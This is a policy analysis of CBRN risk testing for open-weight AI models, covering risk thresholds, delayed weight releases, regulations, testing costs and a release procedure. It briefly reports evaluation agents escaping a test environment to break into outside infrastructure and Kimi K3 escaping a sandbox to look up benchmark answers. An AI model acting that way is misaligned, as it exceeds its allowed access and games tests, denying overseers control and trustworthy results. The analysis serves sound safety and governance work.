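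Testing models the same way at release may not be enough, because two models with the same score could respond differently to further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cautions that a comparison at release does not show how much harm a model could later cause. It recommends new tests after material changes to a model's training, tools or form of release.

Testers could reduce these problems by removing refusals from every model, giving them all the same tools and putting similar effort into fine-tuning each one. That would take a lot of work for 13 models, so testers could do it for only the new model and the two or three strongest models it is compared with.

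### When equally capable models are already available

Supporters of measuring marginal risk can accept all these criticisms and still ask what withholding a given model would achieve. If an attacker can download an equally capable model today, keeping Beam private wouldn't stop them. This is a strong reply, and pointing out that the total risk is too high isn't enough to answer it.

It depends on some conditions, though. Williams and colleagues identify three for misuse when a company lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's. Attackers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The same conditions matter when a developer releases a model's weights. An attacker may know only the famous models, for instance,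 and the experiment by Jones and colleagues showed that models can be more harmful in combination.

Models with equal scores may also differ in how much computing power they need to run. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less than many models of its class. That would help a small company or university, but also an attacker with limited hardware. A proper marginal comparison would therefore include both what each model can do and how much computing power it needs.

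The reply has another weakness when many companies use it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies consider the systems they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Each company could be right that its own restraint would make little difference, even if restraint by all of them would greatly reduce the risk.

Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, because the other four also failed to provide protection. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each operator liable.

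### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. He estimated that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over possible outcomes. There might be no deaths in most years, but there would be a small chance of a pandemic that killed millions.

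Greenblatt started from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and guessed that such models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year (30 million × 0.001). To reach 100,000 expected deaths a year, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. He does expect much of the danger to come from rare, extreme events, and thinks one attack could inspire others.

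The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on how many people both want to carry out such an attack and are at least slightly competent, which nobody knows well. Greenblatt believed that his figure was similar to those of relevant experts, but he didn't publish a detailed model. For scale, a reader who replied to the post calculated from deaths since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics kill an average of about 2.4 million people a year, adjusted to today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths a year would be an increase of about 4%.

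Greenblatt valued the annual damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion, at $1 million to $10 million per life. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights would be that large, but he thought releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep much more powerful AI under control. He put the chance of AI taking over from humans at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths in his calculation. He did not recommend campaigning for these releases, because the harm was certain and the benefit was not. Someone who considers an AI takeover much less likely could accept his estimate of the deaths and reach the opposite conclusion.

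The most important assumption for comparing the two standards is what would happen without these open-weight models. Greenblatt compared a world that has them with one in which nobody had published any and closed models had good safeguards. His estimate of about 100,000 deaths a year is therefore for crossing the threshold at all, not for each further release. If ten equally capable models were available, removing one might save very few lives, while removing all ten would save about 100,000 a year by his estimate. Assessing the marginal risk of each model separately could put every one close to zero and miss almost all of those deaths.

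Nobody has shown that Beam is over this threshold. But Greenblatt did not confidently rule out substantial help from o3 and two other closed models, partly because they outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Beam, whose weights are public, also outperforms the virologists.

### Combining the two standards

A developer can report how its model compares with both a fixed limit and other open-weight models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. It would first check the model against the limit, published before testing began. If the model stayed below the limit, comparing it with other open-weight models would be a sensible way to judge the remaining risk.

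The limit needs to suit the test. On the molecular biology test, a limit halfway to the expert reference would be 16.5%. Every model in Meta's comparison, including Code World Model, scored about twice that or more, so the limit would block even fairly weak models. Raman and colleagues were thinking of overall capability rather than one set of written questions. A better limit might depend on uplift over a web search, as Gupta and colleagues' limit did, or on tasks closer to real laboratory work.

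The hardest case is a model that exceeds the limit when comparable models are already available. The developer should at least say publicly that the model is over the limit, and show that attackers could use the existing models just as easily and cheaply. The burden of proof should be high, because the developer is assessing its own model and wants to release it. Governments would also need to track the total risk from all available models, since no developer's marginal assessment measures it.

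Reflection could have made its comparison more informative with little extra work. Adding ten participants who had only web search would have given its trial a pre-AI baseline, and including Meta's three comparison models in every test would have shown how much the field had changed since May.

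## Closed models whose weights may be released later

Reflection already planned to publish Beam's weights when it tested the model. Other developers first offer a model only as a hosted service and publish its weights days, months or years later. If a developer ran its CBRN tests on the hosted service, with filters and refusals on, the results apply to a different product from the one people get when they download the weights.

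### How a closed model becomes open

Some developers plan from the start to release a model's weights later. In 2019 OpenAI published the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest, so it could watch for misuse before each larger release. The planned delays of 2026 are much shorter. Moonshot and Z.ai have each launched a model as a paid service and promised to release its weights within two weeks.

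Companies also change their policies. OpenAI published no weights for a new language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, and someone judging its plans in 2024 would probably have expected that to continue. A company that buys a developer could publish models the previous owners meant to keep closed.

Developers may also release the weights of a retired model, because it no longer earns them much. xAI published the weights of Grok-2 in August 2025, about a year after launching the model. It had published Grok-1's weights in March 2024, a few months after the chatbot came out. The Grok-1 weights were from before xAI trained the model for conversation, so xAI's customers had never used that version.

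Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. Meta offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models. Neither leak seems to have involved breaking into a server. A leak becomes more likely as a developer gives copies to more people, even if its own security is excellent.

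Hackers could steal a closed model's weights. No pattern of such thefts has been documented, but theft may get easier as models improve at hacking. In summer 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### Five delayed releases

| Model | First available as a service | Weights published | Delay | CBRN test published before the weights |
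|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months | None found |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About a year | None found |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 days | None found |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | August 28, 2026 | 14 days | None found |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | November 4, 2026 | 12 days | None found |

The companies or a government may have tested any of these models privately, but a hospital or university deciding whether to download one of the five had no public CBRN result for it.

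Kimi K3 had the most outside scrutiny before its weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment, covering only cyber, on July 23, four days before the weights were released (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The public had little other information, because Moonshot had left further detail on training and evaluation to a later technical report, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In August, after the release, the model drew attention for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

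According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, Z.ai would test and strengthen its controls, and selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports results for coding, agent tasks and hacking, but no CBRN test.

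Even a short delay can be useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get access to it. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. But two weeks is far too short to develop a vaccine or improve hospitals' defences against a chemical attack. For CBRN hazards, the delay is mainly useful for testing the model.

People had been using Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Z.ai released its weights around the time it confirmed that the model was its own, while still holding back the larger model's weights. Outside evaluators could hardly have asked Z.ai for early access, because they didn't know the model was Z.ai's.

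Moonshot removed security-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning (training by reward), but kept general coding. To measure the effect, the company gave the model recently disclosed software flaws and counted how many it could turn into a working attack within three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version trained with the security-related material solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

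Like the data filtering used for some biological models, Moonshot's reported cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills stays in place when the weights are published, but the reduction was modest. The original Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier's summary of the launch post mentions no CBRN test and no similar cut to biological or chemical data. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were available on Hugging Face.

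xAI had much more time, but Ho and Berg found no published biological testing by the company two months before it released Grok-2's weights. Its later benchmark scores are for Grok 4.

The three delays of 2026 were too short for thorough outside testing. Even if testers had received a copy on the first day, they would have had less time than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, and less than the 20 business days the EU's code suggests.

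### Why the earlier result expires

The most obvious reason for a new test is that system-level safeguards don't come with the weights. People who host the model themselves can also get around its trained refusals, however robust those refusals are, as NIST (2026) notes in its summary of the GLM-5.2 tests.

Users can also train the model further. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. The two have the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to additional training. Similarly, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. Both developers had far more expertise and computing power than most people who download a model, but their results show that a test of one version can seriously underestimate what a well-funded group could make from the same base model.

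More training doesn't necessarily improve every ability. GLM-5.3 scored 91.7% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and CAISI had measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2. The training that more than doubled the model's score for exploiting software flaws seems to have made little difference to its general science ability, though the comparison is rough because different groups ran the two tests and both scores are close to the maximum. A developer that finds a large change in cyber ability still has to test biology and chemistry separately.

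Tools can make a model more capable even without further training. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model that knew little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. If the original test didn't allow web access, it may understate what people can get from a downloaded copy connected to a search engine.

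The models used for comparison will also have changed. When xAI published Grok-2's weights in August 2025, people could already download DeepSeek R1, which was probably more capable. An old model's marginal risk tends to fall as better open-weight models appear, so a retest could well support publishing it.

Testing methods also improve. SecureBio and its partners introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, after xAI had launched Grok-2 but before it published the weights. A CBRN evaluation before the weight release could therefore have included a test that did not exist at launch.

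When a developer publishes a closed model's weights, only earlier findings of no concern need to be checked again. If testers have already shown that the model can give dangerous help, that finding still holds for the same weights.

### What laws and frameworks say about a later release

Many rules apply when a developer launches a new model or modifies an existing one. Publishing the weights of a model already on sale does not clearly count as either.

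The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering the later release of a closed model's weights. Signatories choose their own triggers for evaluation, but they must also update their safety report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must complete the update before making that change available in the EU. Releasing the weights would clearly undermine a safety case that depends on filters, but the company is the first to judge whether its safety case has been undermined.

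Under the code, signatories must also protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them, unless a more capable model is already available for download. This exception is reasonable if the protected model is weaker than the downloadable one in every respect, but less convincing if it is weaker overall and better at biology.

In California, a company that publishes the unaltered weights of last year's model could argue that SB 53 doesn't require another summary of its risk assessments, because the model is neither new nor substantially modified. The company's own framework might still require it to retest the model. The law also requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, but the company must report a theft of those weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

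The voluntary guidance in NIST AI 800-1 treats model theft as a separate misuse risk. It recommends that developers manage the risk of theft while building a model and the risk of misuse before deploying it. This is consistent with checking a model before releasing its weights.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework is unusually clear about later weight release compared with other company frameworks. It lists releasing weights as an example of a change in deployment that could make an existing report on a model's capabilities or safeguards out of date. The framework would then apply to the model again, which essentially means retesting it, but OpenAI decides whether the old report still applies.

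China proposed export controls in October 2026 that could eventually affect weight releases too. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. The reported measures concern cyber rather than CBRN weapons. It is also unclear whether publishing a general-purpose model's weights would count as exporting such technology.

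Researchers have written more about how to stage a release than about when to stop one. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access gradually, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans. One possible stage is a service that lets customers fine-tune the model without receiving the weights, which lets the developer see what they try to train it to do. Casper and colleagues add that a developer wouldn't normally want to restrict the training data for this purpose, because restrictions would hide the misuse it hopes to learn about. For CBRN hazards, limiting such a stage to vetted users would be safer.

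Other intermediate options are less practical. A developer could put part of the model on users' computers and keep the rest on its own servers, but attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. It could also encrypt the weights so that people need its help to run the model. Casper and colleagues report that current methods of this kind work for models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

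Zhang points out that governments recognise restricting weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Zhang leaves the design of a staged-release policy to future work, so a developer that wants such a policy today will have to write most of it itself.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to test every closed model only in the form its customers use, which requires no extra testing. This is adequate for a company that will never publish its weights and can protect them from theft, because its customers will only use the version it tested. If either assumption is wrong, the policy fails, and the company may not find out until someone else has the weights.

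Another policy is to retest a model before releasing its weights. This works particularly well for retired models like Grok-2. Testers can use the latest methods and compare the model with those people can already download, and the company doesn't pay for extra tests on models that stay closed. But the company may be reluctant to act on a bad result. On the day Moonshot launched the Kimi K3 service, it promised a release date for the weights, and customers would have noticed if it had missed that date. Under such pressure, a retest can become a formality. The policy also doesn't address leaks that happen before anyone has decided to release the model.

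A more cautious company could test every closed model as if its weights were public. Before launch, it would make a helpful-only version, try malicious fine-tuning and estimate the worst case. The company would then know roughly how dangerous a theft of the weights would be and, more usefully, which models needed the strongest security.

However, much of this work would be for models whose weights are never released. Each test also creates another dangerous version of the model to protect. The results still go out of date, so a company that releases a model's weights two years later would have to repeat some of the work.

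The fourth policy bases the timing of the full set of tests on a company's stated plans and security. A company that intends to publish the weights, or whose security couldn't stop a capable thief, would run the tests before launch. Other companies would wait until they were considering releasing the weights. This puts the effort where it is most likely to matter. The policy suits Moonshot and Z.ai especially well, since both knew at launch that the weights would be public within two weeks.

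Companies could avoid the tests by saying, perhaps sincerely, that they have no plans to release the weights. Security is also hard for outsiders to assess. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks show that checking the developer's own servers isn't enough, because researchers and customers may also hold copies.

The fourth policy is probably the best of these if it also includes the second, so that a company that said it had no plans to release a model's weights would still have to retest the model before releasing them. There should also be a minimum amount of testing for models that seem likely to stay closed, and the cost of the tests helps to show what that minimum might be.

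### What the extra tests cost

A hypothetical company launches four closed models a year and eventually publishes the weights of one. It spends one unit per model on ordinary CBRN tests, and would spend another 0.4 units per model on the extra tests needed to assess it as if its weights were public.

| Policy | Extra tests each year | Extra cost | What could get out without those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
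| Test only as served | None | 0 | The published model and any stolen one |
| Retest before weight release | 1 model | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | A model stolen before its retest |
| Test all from the start | 4 models | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | Nothing, though results may be out of date |
| Plans and security decide | 1 to 4 models | 0.4 to 1.6 | A model whose plans or security the company misjudged |

If the company waits for the decision, it spends 4.4 units a year instead of 5.6, including the ordinary tests. This saving of 1.2 units, or about 21%, is worthwhile but depends on two conditions.

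The first is that the check before release is binding. If the company is in a hurry and skips it for one release in three, its average extra cost falls to about 0.27 units a year. That could look like efficiency in the testing budget, but the company now publishes an untested model about once every three years.

The second condition is that nobody steals the weights first. If each model has a 2% chance of being stolen before any retest, the company can expect 0.08 thefts a year (4 × 0.02), or one every 12.5 years. Testing everything from the start would cost an extra 15 units over that time (12.5 × 1.2). If the chance is 10%, the company can expect a theft every 2.5 years, and the extra cost per theft would be 3 units. Nobody has good figures for the probability of theft, which will differ between a company with a large security team and a start-up.

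Whether 15 units is too much depends on what the company does with the results. The main benefit of testing early is that the company can protect its most dangerous models better, and it can learn much of what it needs for that from a helpful-only version. Testing can't bring stolen weights back, and a company that discovers a theft could run the tests then, although it may not discover the theft for months.

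As a compromise, the company could test a helpful-only version of all four models with web access, and save the other tests, including malicious fine-tuning, for the one whose weights it plans to release. If the helpful-only test accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 units needed to test a model fully, the total would be 0.7 units a year (4 × 0.1 + 0.3), less than half the 1.6 units needed to test all four fully. If a helpful-only version scored close to a capability threshold, the company would do the remaining tests on that model too, even if it didn't plan to release the weights.

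### A procedure for later releases

A developer could put this into practice in six steps:

1. Declare release plans at launch. The developer says whether it will publish the weights, might publish them or has no plans to, and who would make the decision. For testing purposes, "might" should count as "will". It is better to promise weights "after testing, probably this autumn" than to name a date, because a fixed date makes a bad result harder to act on.

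2. Keep a testable copy. This means the exact weights, a helpful-only version, the settings and tools from the original tests, and the questions and answers. Without these, nobody can tell whether a higher score a year later comes from the model or from a better test. If the public version will differ from the hosted one, as Grok-1's did, the developer has to test the files it is actually going to publish. It also has to protect these copies from theft.

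3. Set the retest trigger in advance and put it in the company's published framework. A decision to publish the weights should always trigger a retest, and so should a plan to give them to customers or researchers. Further training should trigger one if the weights may become public, as should evidence of a leak. The rule should also cover a smaller model that the company has trained to imitate the closed one.

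4. Allow time for outsiders. Twenty business days is a reasonable minimum, and a laboratory trial would need months. The testers should cover more than biology, with a government laboratory handling the nuclear part. They may also need to borrow computing power. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and few independent groups have the hardware to run a model that large.

5. Decide by comparing the results with a limit set before the tests began. The developer can publish the weights, weaken the model first, give access only to vetted users or keep the model closed. Unclear results will be common. Zhang quotes a warning from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 that ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Stronger filters won't help once the weights are public, so a company with unclear results should wait. Someone who isn't responsible for the model's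 sales should have the power to stop the release.

6. Publish the results no later than the weights. The report should give the version, date, comparison models and result for each hazard, and say which hazards nobody tested. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, which could serve as a checklist for the benchmark results. The report can leave out details that would help an attacker. If the developer has decided against publishing the weights, it should announce that too, so that others considering a similar release know there may be a problem.
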